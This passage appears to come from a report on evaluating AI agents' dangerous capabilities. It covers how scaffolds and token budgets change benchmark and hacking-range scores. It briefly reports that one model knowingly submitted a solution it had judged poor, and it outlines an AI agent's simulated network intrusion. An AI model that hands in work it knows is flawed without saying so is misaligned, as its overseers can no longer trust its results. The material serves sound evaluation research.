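Quick feedback is of little use if the model cannot tell from it what to change. In the simulated experiments of Ríos-García and colleagues, the agent received results directly, but even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60% on the broadest versions of two tasks, identifying molecules and identifying the substances in a chemical sample. In the same two areas, the chance that every attempt in a series would succeed fell below 5% after four to six attempts. This may not matter to an attacker who can check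 results, because one success is enough, but an attacker who cannot check needs an agent that is right nearly every time.

### Does the ability belong to the model or the scaffold?

The phrase "latent capability" suggests that a scaffold only brings out an ability the model already has. Kojima similarly described knowledge "hidden inside LLMs". *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines the term more precisely, calling a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal signals as it runs) can elicit it, and absent if the model needs further training to acquire it. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) say that a model has a capability, roughly, if it would usually succeed if it tried. Neither definition settles how to treat tools such as a calculator, which helps a model get more sums right without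 making it better at arithmetic.

The ARC-AGI-3 results have led to a dispute over this question. OpenAI holds that much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion was "not inherent to the model" and came from settings in the official scaffold. On this view, the low score was a measurement error. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, is more reserved. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in a plain scaffold, where the model had to choose which notes to keep, and 99.9% in a richer one that preserved its hidden reasoning and summarised long histories. ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. The plain scaffold shows how models compare under identical conditions, and ARC Prize expects a future general intelligence to manage with it. The richer scaffold shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number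 came from a harness, not the model* goes further and credits the scaffold for Astra's high score. It points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the richer scaffold even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the plain one.

OpenAI has the better case on memory. The richer scaffold gave Astra no information about the games and only kept what the model had worked out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored at most 38.3% on the public games with similar memory settings, so memory alone does not explain Astra's near-perfect score. By the same reasoning, a model deserves less credit when the scaffold supplies knowledge of the task. An agent that identifies a molecule after receiving almost the entire solution has shown very little ability of its own, as would an attack agent that follows an expert's detailed plan. Scaffolds that let the model write its own tools fall between these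 cases. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a scaffold where it could execute code, and Astra wrote maze solvers and other small programs for the games. ARC Prize calls those results the combined performance of the model and its tools, although the model wrote the tools.

The share of variation in success that scaffolds explain depends on how different the scaffolds are, so statistics cannot settle in general whether the model or the scaffold matters more. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute 41.4% of the explained variation to the model's reasoning ability and 1.5% to the scaffold, but they compared only two simple loops with the same tools. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared a wider range of scaffolds, including some built for particular tests, and found that scaffolds explained more than models did.

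The combined performance of the model and scaffold matters first in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a victim suffers the same harm whichever part supplied the skill. But which part supplied it still matters when deciding whether to release the model. To find out, evaluators can run an older public model in the same scaffold. If it does equally well, holding back the new model prevents little, because attackers can already assemble the system. If only the new model succeeds, releasing it gives attackers the part they lacked.

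## How much does the scaffold change the score, and is the effect shrinking?

Researchers have measured the effect of scaffolds by running the same model on the same tasks in several scaffolds. The score differences range from nothing measurable to about 80 points out of 100. Much of that spread comes from each team's choice of weaker scaffold.

### Two early measurements

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test may not be the same size of improvement as a ten-point gain on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such gains into training computation. Suppose a scaffold raises the score of a model trained with computation C to q. If training a model to score q without the scaffold would take computation C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the scaffold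 raises the score on this test as much as training with five times the computation would.

Their clearest example for agents is LATS, a scaffold in which the model explores several lines of action, tests the code it writes and reflects on its failures. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS outscored GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. Common estimates put GPT-4's training computation at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so LATS raised GPT-3.5's score by more than a roughly tenfold increase in training computation did. But LATS also used about 80 times as much computation per problem, because it tried five continuations at each of up to eight steps and called the model twice for each.

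Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their figures from papers by researchers who may have picked benchmarks that favored their own techniques. The measure also gives huge values wherever extra training helps little. On a question-answering test, Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from LATS over a simpler agent at about 400, but they based this on a trend with only two data points and called it very uncertain. They gave no figure for many scaffolds, because a bare model cannot play Minecraft or run laboratory equipment, which leaves no starting score to compare with. The measure therefore leaves out some of the cases in which a scaffold matters most.

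For *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues built a deliberately simple scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. With this scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the SWE-bench software problems. The same model solved 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it.

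Pimpale and colleagues then extended both trends and forecast that the best models would reach 54% by January 2026 with the simple scaffold and 87% with the best public scaffolds. With the simple scaffold, they would reach 90% in January 2028, almost two years later than with the best ones. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the forecasts for January 2026 were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues thought this was probably because far fewer people had worked on scaffolds for Cybench. If they were right, a small gap on a dangerous task may only mean that nobody has yet tried very hard to build scaffolds for it.

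The 29-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet reflects more than scaffolding alone. The 62.2% was the top entry on a public leaderboard, where the best scaffolds often use more computation and contain advice specific to the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and writing a test. An attacker with a new kind of target would have to work out the equivalent advice first.

### The 2026 comparisons

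Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, published the hypotheses and method before collecting data. GAIA is a set of 466 questions that test general assistants and require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest level, and 86 from Level 2, and planned three attempts at each question for every combination of five models and three scaffolds. The first scaffold, ReAct, is a plain loop like the one in the info.txt errand. In the second, planner-actor-rater, the model takes each role in turn, and as rater it reviews progress and can demand a revision. In the third, plan-first, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

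The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. Level 2 has two columns because a technical fault spoiled some of the Claude models' attempts.

| Model | Level 1, spoiled attempts removed | Level 2, spoiled attempts removed | Level 2, spoiled attempts counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
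| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The most quoted result is Opus 4.7's 28-point gain, from 56% with ReAct to 84% with the planner-actor-rater scaffold, but it is probably too high. The fault occurred mainly in the two more structured scaffolds, so counting the spoiled attempts as wrong understates those scaffolds' scores. But removing the spoiled attempts would overstate the scores if the fault occurred more often on hard questions, which is plausible because it happened when the model fetched web pages. When Starace kept only the questions for which every combination had at least one clean attempt, the gaps stayed close to the lower figures, which count spoiled attempts as wrong.

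The 28-point gap may also owe as much to the tools as to the planning. By mistake, the ReAct scaffold had a full web browser instead of the search tool the other two had, and it had no text editor. Both structured scaffolds clearly beat ReAct for Opus at Level 2. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money. A scaffold that requires a plan may partly replace thinking the model would otherwise do unprompted, in which case the structured scaffolds would add less in normal use. Because the best score minus the worst can never be negative, chance alone produces a gap of a few points, which is a reason not to read much into GPT-5.5's figures.

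Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Within the Claude family, this held at Level 1, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku, the weakest model, to 3 for Opus, but not at Level 2. A statistical test across all the data rejected the prediction. Opus gained the most from structure, and some other models did worse with it. Haiku scored only 22.6% at Level 1 with the plan-first scaffold, clearly below its scores with the other two scaffolds. The same scaffold gave Gemini 86.0% at Level 2, the highest score in the study at that level and the lowest cost per correct answer.

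Gundlach and colleagues found the same unevenness in a larger but less controlled set of results, covering 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The leaderboard runs models on each benchmark in a general scaffold and usually also in one built for that benchmark. In the strongest cases, switching to the specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance ordinarily falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch equals roughly two years of progress.

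On one benchmark of scientific programming, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code made every model cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, a specialised scaffold helped some models and harmed others. When two models picked at random were both moved from one GAIA scaffold to the other, they had only a 58% chance of keeping their order, compared with 50% if the order were random. However, Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the order of the models stable. A stable order is not enough for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the evaluator needs to know whether a model can do the dangerous task.

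The hundredfold figure is an extreme case, and it depends on which scaffolds are compared. The leaderboard's general scaffold makes the model write Python code for every action, including a web search, which may suit some models badly. The specialised scaffolds may be so closely fitted to their benchmarks that they would help little elsewhere. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge both limits and call the analysis, which Claude Opus carried out under their direction, a first pass.

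The largest scaffold effect on a recent model is on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, in a plain scaffold and a richer one. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the plain scaffold and 98.6% in the richer one, a difference of about 36 points. At low effort it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, a difference of about 80 points. The richer scaffold was also cheaper at maximum effort, at $17,332 against $26,098, because Astra did not have to work things out again. ARC Prize's headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are a less fair comparison because the two runs used different reasoning settings.

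When two models are compared using different scaffolds, a gain from the scaffold can be mistaken for a gain from the model. According to TNW, many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the plain scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% in the plain scaffold, so most of the gap remains when both models use the same one.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

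METR's result points the other way. It measures time horizons mostly with two of its own scaffolds, a version of ReAct and the more complicated Triframe, in which one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, several copies propose actions and others rate the proposals. Sceptics argued that commercial products must do better because developers have put so much work into them. In February 2026 METR therefore compared Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code with the one it had measured in ReAct, and GPT-5's time horizon in Codex with the one it had measured in Triframe.

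METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons to see how much they depended on the choice of tasks. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but is not statistically significant. Earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also shown no major improvement from these products.

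The transcripts suggest part of the reason. Developers design these products for users who check in on the work, but METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often ended by offering to do more. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of a four-step plan, but submitted it anyway. In a task with a limited number of queries, it repeatedly used most of them in a script that did not print the answers. METR also quadrupled Claude Code's token budget to 32 million, which barely changed the result.

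METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, the variant OpenAI trained for Codex. The staff member who ran the comparison doubted that using this variant would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be a large effect. METR's integration with the two products was also somewhat rough, and better instructions might have moderately improved their performance.

Two scaffolds that tie on METR's tasks may not be equally good on long ones. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an online critique from April 2026, first claimed that METR had never tested Claude Code or Codex, but withdrew the claim when a reader pointed to the test. Its complaint about sample size still stands. METR's suite has 228 tasks, but 82 of them take a person less than four minutes. The later Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of these, so they are almost no help in measuring how it handles a day's work. A METR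 researcher replied that the wide error bars come mainly from uncertainty about the tasks, so differences between models are usually more certain than the error bars suggest. The same reasoning should apply to two scaffolds tested on the same tasks. But the suite could still miss a scaffold's advantage if it appears only on very long tasks.

### Why all of these results can be true

The weaker scaffold was much better in some comparisons than in others. METR's agents had working tools and generous token budgets, and Starace notes that METR had earlier spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its time-horizon study. ARC Prize's plain scaffold, by contrast, discarded most of Astra's reasoning. Fixing a problem like that can add tens of points, while refining a scaffold that already works may add nothing.

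METR describes Codex as a simple loop with a long set of instructions, and Triframe as having more components. GPT-5 did slightly better in Triframe, so METR's result is also not evidence that complicated structure is useless. The test shows that a product's popularity and polish do not guarantee a higher score on unattended work.

None of the 2026 comparisons includes a bare model, since even the weakest scaffolds had a loop that fed results back to the model. These results therefore bear on the strong conclusion rather than the modest one. Gundlach and colleagues note that many of their scaffolds would look far more impressive against a baseline without tool calls.

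The scaffold's effect also depends on the task. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, what an agent learned fifty moves ago may decide the next move, so an agent that loses that reasoning plays much worse. An agent with a command line can write notes to a file, which probably makes METR's tasks less sensitive to how the scaffold handles memory. Software repair follows a regular pattern of finding the fault, fixing it and running the tests, which engineers can build into the scaffold. The effect may be small on tasks that involve little multi-step work. Starace cites work by Gringras on safety benchmarks, with 62,808 observations, which found only small scaffold effects when the question format stayed the same. Specialist hacking systems are a separate case because their builders can put a lot of expert knowledge into the software.

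Finally, a scaffold has to fit its model. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning as a conversation continues, so a scaffold that discards this reasoning tests the model under conditions it was not trained for. Using the same scaffold for every model therefore does not guarantee equal treatment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the dispute is over whether ARC Prize's standard set-up used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked newer features.

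The fit between model and scaffold can also explain why two findings about Claude Code seem to conflict. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research from its code and data, while METR found no advantage over ReAct. The two studies used different tasks and baselines. METR's early measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 the reverse, so METR compared each product with whichever of its own scaffolds suited the model.

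A poor fit between scaffold and model is easy to mistake for a weak model. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, coding agents compared the models' recorded reasoning with a winning strategy for each game and sorted the failures into types. That analysis led OpenAI to examine GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. The model looked weak in them until OpenAI traced much of the trouble to the discarded reasoning. The cause can be hard to identify from a transcript, because a model that cannot learn a game's rules and a model that has lost its earlier reasoning about them can leave very similar transcripts.

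### Do better models need less scaffolding?

The scaffold's effect may be shrinking because developers build techniques that work into their models and interfaces. They trained models to reason step by step, so asking for it in the prompt now adds little. They may be doing the same with memory. A programmer who uses OpenAI's current interface can keep GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning from one step to the next by passing along a single identifier, which would once have needed custom code. Stronger models can also make their own tools, as Astra did when it wrote maze solvers for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Gundlach and colleagues consider the possibility that future models will design whatever they need on the spot, though they think this is the less likely outcome.

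Some ARC-AGI-3 results support this view. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's two memory settings. *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, published by Agno, a company that makes agent software, reports that the same model scored 96.15% on those games in Agno's own scaffold. Good engineering beyond the two memory settings therefore seems to have added almost 58 points to Sol's score. Astra, with little beyond preserved reasoning and summaries, scored 98% or more at every setting except "none", so a more elaborate scaffold could have added at most two points at those settings.

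This evidence has obvious weaknesses. Anyone can play the public games and adjust a scaffold until it wins them, whereas Astra's scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish. Scaffold vendors also have a reason to advertise large gains. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares its own result for Claude Opus 5 with the 30.16% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists as verified. Strands Agents presumably used the public games, so the difference between the two scores does not isolate the effect of its scaffold.

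The effect could also grow, if stronger models make better use of a scaffold. Davidson and colleagues observed in 2023 that many techniques worked only once models were large enough. On GAIA's harder questions, Opus gained more from structure than the smaller Claude models did. Basic memory has not become less valuable either. OpenAI's two settings added 25 points for Sol in July 2026, and similar features added 36 for Astra at maximum effort in September. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so, partly because a company such as Anthropic can train its model inside its own scaffold while adjusting the scaffold to the model. They have no proof yet that this has produced an advantage.

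Percentage points can mislead both sides. Suppose a scaffold multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by four for every model. A model that solves 5% of the tasks without the scaffold solves 17% with it, a gain of 12 points. A model that starts at 33% rises to 67%, a gain of about 33 points, and one that starts at 95% rises to 99%, a gain of 4. If researchers keep testing new models on an old benchmark, the gap in points will shrink as scores approach 100%, even if the scaffold is as useful as ever on harder tasks. This could explain why Starace's gap for Opus almost vanished at Level 1 and reappeared at Level 2.

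Measured in odds, the scaffold's effect shows no clear decline between the older and newer evidence. The gap Pimpale and colleagues reported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is equivalent to multiplying the odds of success by about 3.3. Starace's largest gap, for Opus 4.7, is equivalent to multiplying them by about 4.1. These figures come from different benchmarks and both probably overstate the scaffold's effect, so they can't establish a trend in either direction.

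The evidence suggests that the effect is shrinking, but only for scaffolding beyond the basics. On many tasks, a competent loop with tools and memory now does about as well as a much more elaborate product, and newer models may need less help beyond that. There is no sign that they can do without these basics. Evaluators should also be wary of applying an average from ordinary benchmarks to dangerous tasks. The difficult decisions concern models that succeed at a dangerous task only some of the time, and a scaffold can change the score most for those models.

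To settle the dispute, researchers would need to test several generations of models from different developers in the same few scaffolds: a single prompt, a simple loop with memory and the best public design. They would also need to tune a scaffold for each model, because an old scaffold may stop helping only because it doesn't suit newer models. Every scaffold should have the same computing budget, the scaffold builders should not know the tasks, and some tasks should be too hard for any current agent. The effect would be shrinking if the tuned scaffold's advantage over the simple loop, measured in odds of success rather than percentage points, fell from one generation to the next on tasks that were moderately difficult for each generation. Gundlach and colleagues say that their data cover too short a period to show such a trend.

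The main obstacle is a shortage of suitable tasks. One reply to the critique of METR estimates that the human timings for two of METR's task collections took several researcher-years of work, and even those timings are incomplete. METR and the research group Epoch AI have since built a set of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, but according to METR's researcher, models seem to have partly mastered it while it was still in development. ARC Prize now reports results for its plain and richer scaffolds separately, which could eventually make it possible to track the scaffold's effect across many models. However, Astra already scores near the maximum with the richer scaffold, so later models have almost no room to improve on that result.

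## How much computation should the tested agent be allowed?

The retries and checks that a scaffold makes possible use tokens, so an evaluator who builds a good scaffold but allows it only a small token budget may see little of its effect.

A token budget that looks large can run out quickly because the model rereads its whole context at every call. If the context averages 50,000 tokens and the scaffold calls the model 200 times, the agent reads 10 million tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents doing programming tasks used about 1,200 times as many tokens as multi-round chats about code, and that input tokens drove the cost. Evaluators must also decide whether to count text cached from earlier calls. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which gave four commercial agent systems 100 million tokens per task, counts it. Excluding cached text would shift a curve of score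 against budget sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape, so 50 million tokens in one laboratory's report may not represent the same amount of computation as 50 million in another's.

A long run also exceeds the model's context window. Scaffolds handle this with context compaction, in which the model writes a summary to replace the earlier turns. Without compaction, an agent would have to stop when its context was full, even if it had most of its budget left.

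A fixed token budget runs out on the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July 2026, compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of AISI's hacking tasks with the time a skilled human would take. Token use follows a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times the tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise faster than the exponent implies, since an hour is only sixty times as long as a minute, so they are best read as rough orders of magnitude. Whatever the exact rate, a failure on a long task under a fixed budget may mean only that the agent ran out of tokens.

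### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator can use 50 million tokens on one attempt or split them across ten attempts of 5 million each. If a task needs at least 30 million tokens, all ten short attempts will fail, while the long one might succeed. If the task is short and the agent usually fails because it starts badly, ten separate attempts are a better use of the tokens.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on five benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind AISI's July study. They held the total budget fixed and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, splitting the budget into ten short attempts raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the gain was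 under three points, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Short attempts overtook the long one at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but not until 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench. These scores assume that someone can recognise the successful attempt, which favours the short attempts.

### AISI and Irregular's tests of hacking

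Until late 2025, low limits on computation made little difference to evaluation results. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), many models soon stopped making progress because they lost track of their work or could not recover from failures. To find out whether this was still true, AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both gave the agents a form of compaction.

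Older and newer models both did better with a larger token budget, and the newer ones made more use of it. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, which is a little over five points for each of about 4.6 doublings. If the pattern continued, a 35% success rate would take about 100 million tokens, and 50% would take about 650 million.

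In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain this pattern by looking at tasks one at a time. The number of tokens an agent needs for a particular task varies little on a logarithmic scale, so success on that task rises steeply around one budget. Different tasks need very different budgets, so each doubling of the budget lets the agent complete another group of tasks.

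The individual runs were cheap. At AISI's limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid under $1 for easier tasks, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 for a few. Repetition makes testing expensive, since at $10 each, ten attempts at every task in a 71-task suite would cost about $7,100 per model.

AISI could not say how much of the improvement came from the scaffold rather than the model. Compaction is part of the scaffold, and models without it might have gained much less. But AISI compared its models in the same type of scaffold, so the newer models' larger gains probably reflect differences between the models themselves. The samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

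### Beyond hacking

Long runs suit hacking unusually well because an agent can test each exploit as it goes. McFadyen and colleagues therefore ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks from other fields. Every run used the same simple ReAct loop and compacted the context at 130,000 tokens. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the runs, the agents learned whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned). In the other half, they learned only that the answer had been received. The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that published evaluations typically use and the largest that McFadyen and colleagues tried.

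| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tried (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
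| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

AISI's own summary of the work reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The two software results look inconsistent with this because the comparisons start from different token budgets. Published software evaluations already allow many millions of tokens in their longer runs, and by then the agents have made most of the gain. The FrontierMath figure is less reliable than the others because it comes from only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

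HealthBench is the clearest case in which more computation did not help. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. They had no tools and little way to check their answers, and AISI suggests that extra computation does little where feedback is weak or absent. A test of written advice in biology may behave more like HealthBench than like a hacking exercise, although none of these benchmarks tests that directly. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when agents learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they did not. A real user with no answer key should expect a gain nearer the lower figure.

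McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI results for ten models on the 71 hacking tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in token budget. This pattern was strong on the hacking tasks, weaker on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and barely present on the other three benchmarks. Newer models improved on earlier generations mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less consistently by using fewer tokens. They still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

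The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a more cautious account of the trend. It reports no consistent change over time in how much models gain per token, and finds that performance eventually levels off for models from every release period. But it also finds that the largest useful budget keeps growing. On either account, a limit that was high enough for last year's models may be too low for this year's.

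### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, is AISI's clearest example of a task where a low budget hides what an agent can do. The agent starts with access to a small, undefended network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse-engineering unfamiliar software. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

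Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected users in April 2026, was the first model to finish. In AISI's tests, it finished three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished six times in ten and GPT-5.5 three times in ten.

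No model that AISI tested finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completed attacks, even by the model that later completed most of its attempts. Counting the steps each agent completes gives some earlier warning, because an agent that gets halfway before its budget runs out has shown more capability than an agent that stops at the first machine.

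In McFadyen and colleagues' analysis of runs of up to 100 million tokens, three of the five models were still improving, so even this much computation was not enough to reach their limits. The other two had levelled off, probably because the older, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could get no further and the newer, Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

### How the budget changes a time horizon

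AISI also estimates models' 80% time horizons on hacking tasks. It normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task, a limit it keeps low so that old and new models remain comparable. When it recalculated the horizons at 50 million tokens in the July study, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the estimate for the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than it looks. In May the longest task in AISI's suite was 12 hours, so unless AISI had since added longer ones, the estimate exceeds the length of any task the models attempted. The suite then had only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few human timings for them, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI wrote in May that without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The evidence that a larger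 budget lengthens the horizon is strong, but the sevenfold increase is only a rough estimate.

The budget also changes the apparent speed of progress. In February, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the small budget. For models released in the year before the July study, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times for that period of 40 to 50 days at the large budget and 67 to 91 days at the small one.

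Newer models gain more from a larger budget, so the measured growth between models depends on the budget used. Suppose a larger budget raises an older model's time horizon from 30 minutes to 1 hour and a newer model's from 2 hours to 14. The horizon then grew fourfold between the two models at the small budget and fourteenfold at the large one. Evaluators who want to measure a trend therefore have to test every model at the same budgets. They also have to go well above the budget that suited the oldest model if they want to know how dangerous the newest one is.

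### Choosing a budget by cost per success

Irregular proposed judging how far above by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. When the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a success, this is also the average amount they would spend by retrying until one attempt worked.

Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at one hard task, tokens cost $1 per million, and every run stops as soon as it succeeds. One attempt succeeds after 4 million tokens. Another 7 take 8 million on average, 16 take 15 million, 12 take 30 million and 4 take 60 million. The remaining 60 never succeed. The evaluator can then work out what each limit would have cost:

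| Limit per attempt (tokens) | Successes in 100 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1 | $499 | $499 |
| 10 million | 8 | $980 | $123 |
| 20 million | 24 | $1,820 | $76 |
| 40 million | 36 | $3,220 | $89 |
| 80 million | 40 | $5,700 | $143 |

The cost per success is lowest with a limit of 20 million tokens. Nearly all the money spent at 5 million goes to runs that stop too early, while most of it at 80 million goes to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular also found that the cost per success on their difficult tasks fell and then rose as the token limit increased. AISI recommends looking for this lowest point to estimate capability without overspending.

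The budget with the lowest cost per success, 20 million tokens, is a good guide to when an attacker with little money would stop and start again, but it understates the most the agent can achieve. In the example, 16 of the 40 successes come after that point. Going from 20 to 40 million tokens adds 12 successes at about $117 each, which a well-funded group could easily afford, and going from 40 to 80 million adds 4 more at $620 each. The method also fails if the evaluator stops before any successes occur. At 10 million tokens, for example, The Last Ones has no successes from which to calculate a cost. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should therefore treat the budget with the lowest cost per success as a minimum and increase it until further spending stops adding solved tasks. AISI is working on a similar rule, a "minimum informative budget" based on whether the range of tasks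 a model can solve has stopped growing.

Larger tasks need more tokens, just as a person needs more paid hours for a 20-hour job than for a 20-minute one, so a large budget does not necessarily mean that an evaluation measures money rather than ability. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates these extra tokens from heavier spending in general and argues that most recent progress probably does not come from unsustainable spending.

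### Why a curve says more than a score

Two models might both solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens, but if one stays at 20% however long it runs and the other climbs to 50%, they pose very different risks. A curve of score against token budget shows this difference, which a single score would miss. The curve also covers attackers with different means. Its left end shows what someone with a few dollars can do, and its right end shows what a well-funded group can do. If tokens become cheaper, the poorer attacker can buy more of them and moves right along the same curve, so the evaluator can see the effect without repeating the test.

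A single score is enough when giving the agent more tokens no longer raises its success rate. METR (2026), in a July review of ways to measure ability, notes that its time-horizon work set token limits high enough for success to level off. To check this in its test of Claude Code and Codex, METR recalculated each agent's score at every level of token use, counting unfinished runs as failures. A sudden rise near the token limit would have suggested that agents were rushing out answers as their tokens ran low. AISI acknowledges that METR's results may mean some software tasks do not benefit from large budgets the way hacking does. The small effect of quadrupling Claude Code's budget also suggests this.

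A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of McFadyen and colleagues' unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. A scaffold that pushed the agent to try a new approach might have made those curves rise further. AISI reads the low end of its curves from the early part of long runs. This can understate what an attack with a small token budget would achieve because, as METR points out in its review, an agent may work differently if it knows its budget. An agent that expects 50 million tokens may explore for the first 2 million, whereas one with only 2 million might immediately try the most likely weakness. Running some attempts with a small budget, and telling the agent what it is, would fix this.

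Readers can't make even the simplest of these checks on many published results. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 42 did not state a token limit.

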